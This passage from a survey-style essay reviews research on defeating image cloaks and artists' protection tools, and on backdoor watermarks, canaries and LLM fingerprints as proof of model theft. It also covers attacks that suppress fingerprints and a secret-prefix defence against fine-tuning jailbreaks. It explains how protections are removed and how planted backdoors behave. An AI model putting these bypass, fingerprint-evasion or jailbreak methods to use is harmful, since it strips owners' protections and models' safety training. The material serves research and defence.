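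These results are only weak evidence that waiting for newer models defeats a cloak. MagFace and CLIP both came out before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. So the cloaks failed on models that their designers hadn't used, which isn't quite the same as failing on later models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time better in a separate experiment with ordinary image classifiers. They computed perturbations on four of the best classifiers available in 2015 and tried them on models from other years. The perturbations transferred well to models of that period and had almost no effect on much later ones.

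Updating Fawkes did not help users whose old photos were already in a trainer's collection. On Celeb1M, the error rate was 100% when version 1.0 had cloaked all of a user's photos, but 6% when version 0.3 had cloaked half of them and 1.0 the other half. A single uncloaked photo could also greatly reduce the protection. Most people already have uncloaked photos online, and a trainer could choose to use only photos posted before the first cloaking tools existed.

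The adapted CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best extractors on photos without cloaks, which might make a company hesitate to adopt it. But a service can run a more accurate extractor first and use the adapted CLIP only when the match looks doubtful. In the experiments, fewer than 2% of photos without cloaks needed the second check, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's.

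The tests used curated photos and only one cloaked user at a time, which may have made the trainer's work easier. Other choices favoured the cloaks. For example, the researchers counted only the first name the recogniser returned, while the police might accept a list of 50 candidates. They also tested extractors rather than a live commercial service, so the exact error rates may not carry over, though the point about old photos doesn't depend on those rates.

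### Fifteen tests of the artists' tools

Protecting images might be easier against style mimicry than against face recognition, because a face recognition service only has to name the person, while a copier has to produce a picture that people accept as a good imitation. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this difference is enough to make artists' protection tools effective.

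The researchers chose three protection tools. Glaze and Mist both perturb a picture so that the generator's encoder represents it incorrectly. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake pictures of individuals, disrupts the part of the generator that removes noise. The researchers tested each tool against five forgers, one who trains on the protected pictures as they are and four who each use a different bypass, for fifteen scenarios in total.

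One bypass adds random noise to the picture. Two others have an existing image model redraw it, which replaces much of the fine detail, including the perturbation, with detail the model generates. The fourth is more elaborate and requires access to the generator's internals. The first three only change the pictures before training begins, so a forger could also use them with a commercial service that accepts uploads for fine-tuning. The most successful of them used techniques that already existed when the protections came out.

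The study covered ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with 18 pictures from each. The researchers assumed that every picture the forger could find was protected, which is more than most artists could manage. For each scenario, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated pictures from ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse". They then hired raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Raters saw two imitations of the same artist, one from a generator trained on protected pictures and the other from one trained on the unprotected originals. Some raters chose the imitation with the higher quality, and others chose the one closer to the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, so each scenario received 500 votes on each question.

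The percentages below show how often raters preferred the imitation made from protected art. A figure near 0% means the protection almost always spoiled the imitation, and 50% means it made no difference. The first number in each cell is for quality and the second for style.

| Tool | No bypass | Random noise | IMPRESS++ | DiffPure | Noisy Upscaling | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6 / 21.8 | 20.6 / 31.2 | 32.2 / 28.6 | 26.6 / 31.0 | 45.0 / 44.0 | 56.6 / 52.4 |
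| Glaze | 22.2 / 30.8 | 29.6 / 35.4 | 35.4 / 27.8 | 32.0 / 37.6 | 39.4 / 41.6 | 56.6 / 51.2 |
| Mist | 9.0 / 19.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 | 37.4 / 31.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 |

Noisy Upscaling, one of the two methods that redraw the picture, was the best single bypass, but raters still preferred the imitation from unprotected art 55–61% of the time, so each tool kept a little of its effect. The last column gives the results for a forger who tries all four bypasses and keeps the result that raters liked best for each prompt. There was only one attempt at the imitation from unprotected art, so this forger would probably score above 50% even if the protections did nothing. The column fairly represents what a patient forger can achieve, but it doesn't show that protected art makes better training material.

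Glaze also did poorly before anyone tried to get around it. Hönig and colleagues calculated from Shan and colleagues' results that raters should have preferred the imitation from Glazed art at most 10% of the time, but raters preferred it 22.2% of the time for quality and 30.8% for style. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to the fine-tuning script, the program that carries out the extra training. Glaze worked with the script its developers shared from their own evaluation, but its protection weakened considerably with the standard public script that Hönig and colleagues had used. The two scripts differed in software library, model and settings.

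The developers' script also made worse imitations from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues suspect this is because the script ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. They illustrate the comparison of scripts with Stas Voloshin's work, but the votes on all ten artists show the same result. An artist can't control which script a forger uses, so a protection that depends on the script is unreliable even against someone who doesn't know the art is protected.

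Results varied a lot between artists. With Glaze and no bypass, raters preferred the imitation from protected art for its quality in 2% of votes for Albrecht Dürer and 40% for Alphonse Mucha. With Noisy Upscaling, the figure was 12% for one contemporary artist and 54% for another. Each percentage comes from only 50 votes, but the spread is too wide to be noise. Glaze gives artists no indication of where they fall in this range.

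The raters were not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to help with a study that might show the tools' weaknesses. Professionals might have noticed faults that the raters missed, although the raters may be more like the people who buy pictures. The study tested an early version of Glaze, 1.1.1. The researchers later tried version 2.0 on Voloshin's work and found it no better against Noisy Upscaling. They did not test Nightshade, which targets the much larger training sets of base models.

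### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team confirmed the main result in its own tests, where Noisy Upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. The team's main technical objection is that the bypass also removes much of the artwork. The method adds heavy noise and lets a model fill in the gaps, so the more of Glaze it removes, the less of the artist's own detail is left for the generator to learn. The team found the damage worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art.

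If so, protection should depend on the kind of art, because brushwork and texture lose much more than smooth, flat colours when a model repaints them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* likewise describes flat-shaded works as easier to clean than textured ones. This matters for the test of version 2.0, because Voloshin draws in a cartoon style, which the Glaze team considers especially vulnerable. But Hönig and colleagues had a good reason to choose this style, since the team had promised better protection for smooth art such as cartoons when it announced version 2.0.

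Raters judged the finished imitations, so lost detail should have affected their votes. They still chose the imitation from cleaned art about 40% of the time, so the loss was modest on average for these ten artists. It may have been severe for the artist whose figure was 12%, but Hönig and colleagues offer another explanation, that the generator imitated this artist badly even from unprotected pictures.

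The team also thinks removal works best on styles the base model already knows, but the votes do little to support this for individual artists. Across the three tools, raters preferred the imitation from art cleaned with Noisy Upscaling 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, who probably appeared little in the training data.

The Glaze team's reply included a software update, Glaze 2.1. The team describes its changes as short-term adjustments that make the perturbation more resistant to Noisy Upscaling, and has shown sample results for a detailed photograph, a highly textured work and a smoother one. It first tested the update against its own version of Noisy Upscaling. After Hönig and colleagues shared their software, the team added new samples and acknowledged that their version produced cleaner pictures. The team has published no preference rates for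 Glaze 2.1, so the size of the improvement is unknown. *GLEAN* (2024), which trained a model to remove Glaze 2.1 perturbations, reports promising results. Version 2.2 adds support for newer graphics cards, according to Shan and colleagues.

The two groups agree that someone may later break a protection, but they disagree about whether artists should use it anyway. The Glaze team expects further attacks, and expects artists to update the tool and treat their pictures again.

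### Finding and cleaning Nightshade pictures

The filters that Nightshade's developers tried found less than half of the poison. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed 100% of clean ones, so a company using it would lose hardly any good data.

LightShed relies on the tools being public, as the prepared trainer did with Fawkes. Its developers made their own protected pictures and trained a network to reproduce only the perturbation in each one. This works because the perturbations are more regular than the pictures, and similar patterns recur across them. The system uses the reproduced pattern to decide whether a picture is protected, then subtracts it to clean the picture. One network can detect perturbations from several tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* adds that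 applying both Glaze and Nightshade to a picture, which artists may do for extra safety, makes the protection easier to detect.

A company that can only detect protected pictures has to discard them, which is a partial success for the owner. Cleaning the pictures would defeat Nightshade, but the evidence on cleaning is more mixed than the evidence on detection. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removed the protection from Nightshade pictures. But Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), one of whom had also worked on LightShed, found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that LightShed did not effectively remove Mist. They cleaned protected photos of cats with a version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist, then trained a generator on the cleaned photos. In over 85% of pairs, raters preferred a picture from a generator trained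 on unprotected photos. The study had only 15 raters and tested Mist rather than Nightshade, but it does show that a high detection rate doesn't guarantee effective cleaning.

LightShed needs examples of each tool's output, so a new version of Nightshade might evade it for a while, but anyone could make new examples as soon as that version was public. According to the University of Cambridge, where the paper's first author works, the researchers hope their results will lead to stronger protections. They share LightShed's code only on request and for research.

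A company could also change its own model instead of the pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) presents an image encoder built to be less sensitive to small perturbations. The paper reports that this encoder reproduced pictures treated with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze better than Stable Diffusion's standard encoder did, and that it resisted Nightshade when a generator was trained further on 10,000 pictures, some of them poisoned.

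### Editing with a different model

Even when a protection is meant to stop editing, which involves no later training, the person editing still chooses the model after the owner has posted the photo. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, March 2026) measured what happens when that model differs from the one the protector used to compute the perturbation.

Researchers tested PhotoGuard, Mist and four other protections on 2,100 editing tasks with pictures of celebrities, animals and objects. They computed every perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5. To remove the perturbations, they adapted an image model with a different internal design, using about 2,000 ordinary pictures and no protected ones. Adapting the model took around four hours on one graphics card, and cleaning each picture took about a minute.

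The table compares each edit with the same edit of the unprotected original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel. A higher ratio means a closer match, and a rise of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

| Protection | Edited with version 1.5 | Edited with version 2.0 | Cleaned, then edited with version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
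| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.87 | 19.35 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.18 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.20 | 17.52 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 19.32 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 18.53 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 15.66 | 19.14 |
| None | – | – | 19.58 |

Switching from version 1.5 to version 2.0 did not help the editor, as the scores hardly changed and fell slightly for four of the six protections. A perturbation can therefore remain effective after a change of model if the new model is closely related to the old one.

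Cleaning with a differently designed model accounted for most of the difference. The last row shows the best score to expect, because it comes from unprotected pictures that went through the same cleaning. Three of the protections ended within half a decibel of that score, while Mist and PhotoGuard kept more of their effect. The last row also gives the Glaze team's objection some support. If cleaning were harmless, the edits of cleaned originals would match the edits of untouched ones almost perfectly, but the match is weaker than that.

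Zhao and colleagues explain why failed transfer is worse for a protector in image editing than in classification. A perturbation that doesn't fool one classifier is still in the picture and may fool another. But if an image model unaffected by the perturbation redraws the picture, the new copy lacks the perturbation, and anyone can edit that copy with any model, including the one the protector used to compute the perturbation.

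The same cleaning restored style mimicry. When a generator had learned from Mist-protected paintings, an automatic classifier assigned its pictures to the right style 0.7% of the time. Cleaning raised this to 99.3%, nearly the same as for unprotected art, and ordinary JPEG compression alone raised it to 90.3%. These numbers look far worse for Mist than the raters' votes did, but they come from only three artists and a weaker perturbation than in the main tests. Hönig and colleagues had also rejected automatic measures of style as unreliable. Zhao and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade.

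They also uploaded protected pictures to five current editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, without cleaning them first. All five edited them about as well as unprotected pictures. An ordinary person with a photo online is most likely to face this situation, but the evidence is only a few example pictures, with no measurements.

A protector could respond by computing the perturbation on a newer editor. Zhao and colleagues did this for PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM using Step1X-Edit, one of the five systems, and the protections disrupted its edits again. Cleaning with a different model then removed most of the effect. Pleimling and colleagues gave the protector advance knowledge of the cleaning model. They recomputed the perturbations for 17 face photos whose protection they had already removed, running the cleaning model after every step so that the next step could allow for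 it. The new perturbations survived cleaning in only 17% of the photos.

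## The case for using attacks as evidence

Proving misuse is in one respect easier than making it fail, which requires defeating every system the taker might build. The owner succeeds if a later test shows where a model came from, even if the taker got a good model out of copied weights or scraped data. The owner also decides when to run the test and has to run it only on the suspect model.

Evidence of copying is worth little if an innocent model would often produce it too. The owner therefore needs to know the false positive rate, which is the chance that an innocent model would produce the same evidence. An owner who can calculate this rate can tell a judge, for example, that an unrelated model would pass the test once in a million tries. Attack techniques are useful here because they make a model do things that nobody would otherwise expect of it.

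### A secret trigger set

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi and colleagues used a backdoor to mark image classifiers. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures, assigns each a random class (one was labeled "automobile"), and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. Another classifier is unlikely to give the same labels unless it was derived from the owner's.

KeyGen, one of the scheme's three procedures, produces a secret marking key and a verification key that the owner publishes. The marking key holds the trigger pictures, their labels and some random strings. The verification key holds a commitment to each picture and each label. A commitment hides its contents until the owner reveals them, and the owner cannot change them in the meantime. The owner can make one by joining the picture to a random string and publishing a cryptographic hash of the two, a short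 code that anyone can recompute from the originals but nobody can reverse.

Mark trains the backdoor into the model. The owner can do this from the start of training or by training a finished model further. In the experiments, every batch of 100 ordinary pictures came with two from the trigger set.

Verify takes both keys and the suspect model and makes three checks. It confirms that the labels are wrong for their pictures, since otherwise someone could commit to a hundred pictures of cats labelled "cat" and claim ownership of any accurate classifier. It opens the commitments to confirm that they contain these pictures and labels. Finally, it runs the suspect model on the trigger pictures and accepts the claim if the model gives the committed label for nearly all of them.

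A marked model should pass this test and be about as accurate as an unmarked one. Adi and colleagues also list three things that should be infeasible:

- removing the mark while keeping the model accurate, even for someone who knows how the scheme works
- proving ownership with the published verification key alone
- preparing keys in advance that would pass against models the claimant has never seen

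They prove that their scheme has all these properties if the commitments are secure and the backdoor is "strong", which roughly means that removing it without the trigger set is as hard as training a new model. Only experiments can show whether real backdoors are strong in this sense. The owner must also publish the verification key before any dispute, for instance on a time-stamped public register. Otherwise, someone could falsely claim a finished model by recording its answers to a hundred unusual pictures and committing to those.

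### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and a court accepts 50 matches out of 100 as proof. An unrelated model that guesses at random matches each label with probability 1/10, so it should match about ten. The probability that it matches at least half is

Σ C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 50 to 100, ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁴

An owner could test a million unrelated models and still have almost no chance of accusing one of them. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, an unmarked classifier matched 7 of the 100 labels, and the marked ones matched all 100.

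The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the matches are independent. The owner makes them independent by drawing the labels at random, even though a real network's answers are not independent. For example, a network that classified nearly every abstract picture as a frog would match only the pictures that happened to get the label "frog", and its chance of reaching 50 matches would be the same as before. The calculation therefore holds for any model, provided that the labels were random and did not influence how anyone made the model. It fails if the claimant picked the labels after seeing the model's answers, or made a false claim by choosing pictures that push most models towards the same wrong answer.

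### Retraining and disclosure

The mark had almost no effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, the marked classifier scored 66.51% and the unmarked one 66.64%. Adi and colleagues then tested whether a thief could remove the mark by retraining the model. They retrained marked models in four ways, using as much data and time as the original training. Models marked from the start of training kept the mark about equally well under all four. Models marked after training lost much of it when the researchers reset the final layer and retrained the whole network.

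Retraining for a different task did more damage. After retraining on STL-10, another set of pictures, a CIFAR-10 model still matched 72% of its trigger labels and a CIFAR-100 model matched 62%. An ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 matched 24%. Verify, which requires nearly all the labels to match, would reject all three. Because the new task had different classes, these tests also required replacing the thief's final layer with the owner's original one, which an owner can do only with access to the inside of the suspect model. The original layer had also learned the secret labels, so the simple calculation of chance no longer strictly applies.

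A thief might add a second trigger set to a stolen model and claim to be its real owner. When Adi and colleagues tried this and then retrained the model, the original set still worked, but the new one lost much of its effect. Retraining could therefore help a court tell which set came first.

Opening the commitments in court reveals the trigger set, and the next thief can train against it. An owner could plant several sets and reveal one in each dispute, but a model can hold only so many before its accuracy drops. Adi and colleagues also sketch a way to prove ownership without revealing the full trigger set. The owner commits to more triggers than the proof requires, and the other side picks about half of them at random for the owner to open. If all of these have wrong labels, most of the rest almost certainly do too. The owner then shows that the model gives the committed labels for the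 unopened triggers, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Adi and colleagues left a practical version as an open problem.

### Why membership inference is not proof

Artists and newspapers are in a harder position than a model's owner because they don't control the training. The obvious tool for them is membership inference, a privacy attack that tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. The attacker usually measures the model's loss on the item, which tends to be lower if the model was trained on it. Several researchers have proposed using the attack as evidence in copyright disputes.

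Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the 2026 survey, argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this is statistically unsound. For a model f, an item x, a score T and a set S of scores that the accuser counts as proof, the false positive rate is

Pr [ T(f, x) ∈ S ], when f trained without x

The probability is over repeated training runs, so estimating it means training the same model many times without x and counting how often the score lands in S. Researchers can do this with small models of their own. They can't do it with ChatGPT, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the training data and repeating the training would be far too expensive.

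Researchers have therefore measured how often the attack wrongly flags other items that the model cannot have seen. Zhang and colleagues use a toy case to show how misleading this can be. In their example, models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by chance, and always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen item. A test that flags any item with a loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x for half of these models, but its error rate measured on the other items would be zero.

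Suitable items for comparison are also hard to find. Articles published after a model's training data ends mention later events, so an older article may score as more familiar even if it was not in the training data. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the stated dates are not always accurate. A company may also have scraped a site long before the cutoff, in which case none of the articles under test were in the data.

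Another proposed test, comparing a published text with drafts the author kept private, can fail because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia, with every excerpt from the novels removed, would still assign a much higher probability to the Harry Potter version because Wikipedia has many pages about him. The test would falsely indicate that the model had been trained on the books.

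### Random canaries

Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the owner to add a random string, called a canary, to the data before publishing it. The canary could be a nine-digit number attached to a news article, or meaningless text hidden in the code of a web page. Suppose the owner writes down 1,000 candidate strings, draws one at random, publishes it and keeps the other 999 private. Later, the owner measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to land at any rank, so it comes first with probability 1/1,000.

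In general, if the owner makes an accusation whenever the canary ranks among the first k of N candidates,

false positive rate ≤ k / N

For any model, at most k of the N candidates can rank in the first k places. The owner drew the canary at random, without reference to the model, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k/N. The owner therefore doesn't need to know anything about the company's data or training methods. Some models will happen to have an unusually low loss on some string, but the owner is unlikely to have drawn that string. For a stricter test, the owner can use a longer list or plant several canaries. The probability that two canaries drawn separately from lists of 1,000 both come first by chance is one in a million.

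Random labels serve the same purpose in Adi and colleagues' trigger set. In both cases the owner supplies the randomness, so the calculation doesn't require a theory of how unrelated models behave.

The canary must not affect anything else that the model might train on, so it can be a meaningless string but not a hero's name. The owner must also be able to convince a court that the canary was drawn at random. Finally, the owner needs a score from the model for every candidate, which a service that returns only text may not provide.

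The formula limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will catch a company that did use the data. A scraper that keeps only a page's visible text will discard a string hidden in the page's code, and a string that appears once among billions of pages may leave no measurable trace. Neither failure makes a false accusation more likely.

Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of proof that needs no preparation, which is to make the model reproduce the owner's text. The New York Times did this in its case against OpenAI. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A long and distinctive passage has so many plausible continuations that reproducing it by chance is virtually impossible. This method helps only owners whose work the model has memorised.

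### Marks spread across a dataset

A canary is a single item, which a company may lose or delete. Radioactive Data avoids this problem by spreading a statistical trace over many images. A similar method works for text. A secret random seed divides a language model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model writes with a slight preference for green words. Other models trained on this text pick up the preference.

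The test is to count the green words. Suppose half the vocabulary is green. In 200 words from an unrelated model, about 100 should be green, and 130 or more would turn up by chance about once in 75,000 tries. As with the trigger set, this assumes that the words are independent evidence, so a stock phrase that appears ten times should count only once. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trace is detectable with a low false positive rate even when only 5% of the training text carries the mark. But because a program has to choose the words, the method is better suited to a company that suspects rivals of training on its chatbot's output than to a novelist.

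A dataset's owner can also plant a backdoor as *BadNets* did, by giving a small share of the samples a trigger and a false label. Unlike unlearnable examples, the data remain useful, which matters to an owner who publishes a dataset for research but forbids commercial use.

*CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends this to speaker verification. Such systems, which banks use over the telephone, for example, decide whether a voice matches one that a customer recorded earlier. Customers enrol after the system has been trained, so the dataset's owner cannot know whose voice the trigger should pass for. Linking a single trigger to every speaker in the data did not work, because the system either failed to learn the link or became bad at telling people apart. Li and colleagues instead sort the speakers into groups with similar voices and give each group its own trigger. To test a system, the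 owner plays each trigger in turn and counts the attempt as a success if the system accepts any of them.

Systems that were not trained on the dataset sometimes accept strangers too, so a single accepted trigger doesn't show that a system was trained on it. In each trial, Li and colleagues also play voices of people who have not enrolled, and they claim ownership only if the system accepts the triggers significantly more often. However, a system might accept the triggers more readily than ordinary voices for some reason unrelated to the dataset. Choosing the triggers at random from a longer list and comparing them with the unused ones would remove that doubt.

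### Thieves who filter the answers

Owners of language models use secret questions with unlikely answers, called fingerprints, as evidence that another model derives from theirs. They either train these into the model or search for questions that already produce an unusual answer. In 2024, a team withdrew its model Llama3-V after outsiders used fingerprints to show that it derived from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit.

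Most tests of fingerprints have covered ordinary changes to a model, such as further training. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who expects a fingerprint. The thief has the model's weights, offers the model as an online service, and has no other model as good. They know which fingerprinting method the owner used but not the secret questions. They can leave the fingerprint in the model as long as the service never shows the owner the fingerprint's answers to those questions.

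An owner can fingerprint a model by training it to memorise an exact answer, and the first word of that answer is then usually the most probable one. A thief can suppress the fingerprint by blocking the most probable words at the start of a reply. Doing this for every reply would also spoil normal answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, so the thief does it only when the first word is suspiciously probable. The owner could avoid this by training the fingerprint in more weakly, but ordinary retraining would then be more likely to erase it.

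Owners can also find fingerprints by searching, but the search produces questions that look like gibberish. A small language model can recognise these as improbable text, which lets the thief's service refuse to answer them.

One scheme trained the model to prefer green words, rather than give fixed answers, when asked about a chosen subject, such as health. This preference also appeared in text on other subjects, so Nasery and colleagues could identify many of the green words by comparing the model's word choices with another model's, and then suppress them.

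They attacked ten schemes. They report that the best attack on each made all the secret questions fail for eight schemes, 94% for the ninth, and 65% for the green-word scheme. The attacks generally lowered the model's score on standard benchmarks by no more than about a tenth. Some of the results were weaker when the owner compared answers less strictly. If the owner accepted the secret answer anywhere in the reply, the attack blocked about 95% of 128 fingerprints from one of the eight schemes, Chain&Hash, and about 90% of those from another, FPEdit. The ninth scheme, EditMF, teaches the model facts about invented novels. When the owner asked each question in four different wordings, the attack still blocked about 95% of the fingerprints in a Qwen model, but only about 70% in a Llama model.

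For an owner who wants evidence, the number of questions that still work matters more than the share that fail. If an owner has 16 fingerprints and the thief blocks 70% of them, about five remain. An unrelated model would hardly ever name the hero of an invented novel, so five correct names should be ample. With the green-word scheme, 35% of answers still showed the mark at a level that unmarked text should reach only 1% of the time. Nasery and colleagues point out that asking more questions would strengthen the owner's case, although the thief might then notice the subject and block it. Saying that they defeated all ten schemes is therefore too strong. But the owner would have no evidence where the thief's service recognised and refused every gibberish question.

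A thief with several models can also combine them to suppress a fingerprint. In January 2026, Fu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, combining a fingerprinted model with two others. For each new word, every model listed its 20 most probable candidates, and the combined system generally kept only those that appeared on at least two lists. The secret answer dropped out because it is probable only in the model that memorised it. This blocked every fingerprint from three of Nasery and colleagues' ten schemes, in each of six models. In the same study, further training on ordinary data removed none of these fingerprints.

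In a second method, each model wrote a full reply and then voted for the other model's reply it rated most natural. This blocked 98% and 100% of the fingerprints from two schemes but only 78% from the third, whose secret answers read more like normal text.

Both methods generally kept or improved the stolen model's accuracy. But all the models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the two helpers were freely available. Someone who steals a model because it is far better than any other has no equally good helpers for it, and Fu and colleagues did not test that case. Running three models also takes more computing power than running one.

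All these filters work only if the thief controls what the owner can see. An investigator with a copy of the weights could query the model directly and would still find the memorised answers.

### Certified watermarks

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of access in *Cert-LAS*, a watermark for text-to-image generators. A trusted authority obtains a copy of the suspect model and looks for the owner's mark. Qi and colleagues prove that the test will still succeed after any change to the weights up to a certain size, even one the thief chose to do as much damage as possible.

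The mark has no trigger, because a small language model could spot the odd words that earlier schemes put in their prompts. Instead, the owner keeps a private copy of the original generator and uses it to classify pictures as cats or dogs. The owner then trains the public version so that its pictures of cats still look like cats to people, but the private classifier labels them as dogs.

To test a suspect generator, the authority makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and counts how often the copies' pictures get the planted wrong answer. It does the same with an unmarked generator for comparison. In the experiments, the rate was 100% for the marked generator and 12.5% for the unmarked one.

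The guarantee comes from the noise. A thief who alters the weights moves the centre of the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the results cannot differ much. In the simplest case, where noisy copies give the planted answer with probability p before the attack, the probability afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r)

Here r is the size of the change, measured in units of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.99, a change of size 1 leaves a probability of at least 0.91, and a change of size 2 leaves at least 0.63. Qi and colleagues combine many such bounds to find the largest change after which the test must still succeed. They also add more noise to the layers that ordinary retraining alters most. The guarantee covered changes up to a size of 1.43 to 1.68, depending on the noise level.

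These are small changes. The average noise was 0.01 per weight, so a size of 1.48 corresponds to a total change of about 0.015 (the L2 norm over all the weights). Deliberate attacks in the experiments had budgets of 0.2 to 0.8. At the largest budget, Cert-LAS had a detection rate of 96.5% with a false positive rate of one in a million, while two earlier watermarks had disappeared. But these attacks were far outside the guaranteed range, so the result is empirical, and a better attack could overturn it.

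The guarantee uses a 5% significance level, which would be a poor basis for an accusation. An authority that tested 100 innocent models at that level would, on average, accuse about five. A stricter level would shrink the range of changes that the guarantee covers. The 5% also accounts only for sampling error in the comparison with one unmarked generator. If an unrelated company's cats looked more like dogs to the private classifier, more samples would only strengthen the false evidence against that company. Qi and colleagues tried several other unmarked generators and the gap hardly changed, which is reassuring, but they have no equivalent of the canary's k/N.

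The guarantee also doesn't cover a thief who trains a new model on the stolen model's pictures, since the new weights need not be close to the old ones. It applies to image generators, so it doesn't repair the language-model fingerprints that Nasery and colleagues broke. A company that runs a stolen model behind an online service is also unlikely to hand over its weights voluntarily, so the owner would probably first need enough evidence from the service's answers to persuade a court to order it.

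## The case for backdoors as locks and traps

The owner of a watermarked model uses the backdoor after a theft to show where the copy came from. A developer can also use a backdoor earlier, to control what a model does and for whom. The operator of a model service is usually the victim of a backdoor, but an operator who also trains the model can plant a trigger, keep it secret and choose which inputs to add it to before they reach the model.

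Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, describe such uses with one formula:

f(x) = U(x) if x contains the trigger, and f₀(x) otherwise

Here f₀ is the ordinary model and U is the behaviour the developer wants to switch on, such as refusing dangerous requests or serving a paying customer. Four such switches were trained into four open language models with seven to thirteen billion parameters. Training each switch took 200 examples with the trigger, 200 without it and a few minutes on a graphics card. On average, the behaviour appeared 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it. The weakest switch, which unlocked privileged medical answers in Gemma 2, worked 82% of the time.

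Planting a switch therefore takes little effort and is fairly reliable. Whether it protects anything depends on how well it withstands people who try to get past it without the trigger.

### A secret prefix for safety

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the company trains and runs the model. But training on even a few harmful questions paired with compliant answers can stop the model from refusing such questions. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that did this through OpenAI's service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

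The company can add its own safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals, but it needs many to outweigh the customer's examples. Wang and colleagues noticed that people who plant backdoors have already solved a similar problem using perhaps 1% of the training data.

In this method, the company first generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It puts the prefix in front of a few safety examples and mixes them into the customer's otherwise unchanged data. After training, it adds the same prefix to every query. The prefix goes in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds the provider's standing instructions, so the customer never sees it.

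The training minimises

− Σ log p(a | s, u) − Σ log p(a | t + s, u)

where s is the system prompt, u the question, a the answer and t the secret prefix. The first sum covers the customer's examples and the second covers the safety examples. If the customer's examples are harmful, the model can fit both sums by complying when the prefix is absent and refusing when it is present. The harmful examples may therefore strengthen the link between the prefix and refusal.

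For the main test, Wang and colleagues used 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in the benchmark. The table shows how often the models answered harmful test questions without a recognisable refusal phrase.

| Model | Before the attack | No defence | Safety examples without the prefix | Safety examples with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
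| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

The models in the last two columns were trained on the same 11 safety examples, so the prefix accounts for the difference. Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure, but GPT-4 also graded the answers for harmfulness and rated the models with the prefix as much safer. The method also worked in a more realistic case, where Wang and colleagues hid the 100 harmful examples among 1,000 examples of summarising conversations. Llama then answered 72.0% of harmful questions without a defence, 22.6% with plain safety examples and 10.6% with the prefix. It summarised conversations almost equally well in all three conditions.

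The resulting model is safe only while the company keeps adding the prefix. When Wang and colleagues left it out, Llama answered 26.2% of harmful questions, eight times the original rate. The prefix also has to be hard to guess, because a customer who guessed it could upload harmful examples containing it and train away its link to safe behavior. Random tokens are therefore the best choice, and they also worked better than readable text. With two readable system prompts as the prefix, Llama answered 7.3% and 7.6% of the harmful questions.

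### Passwords and wake words

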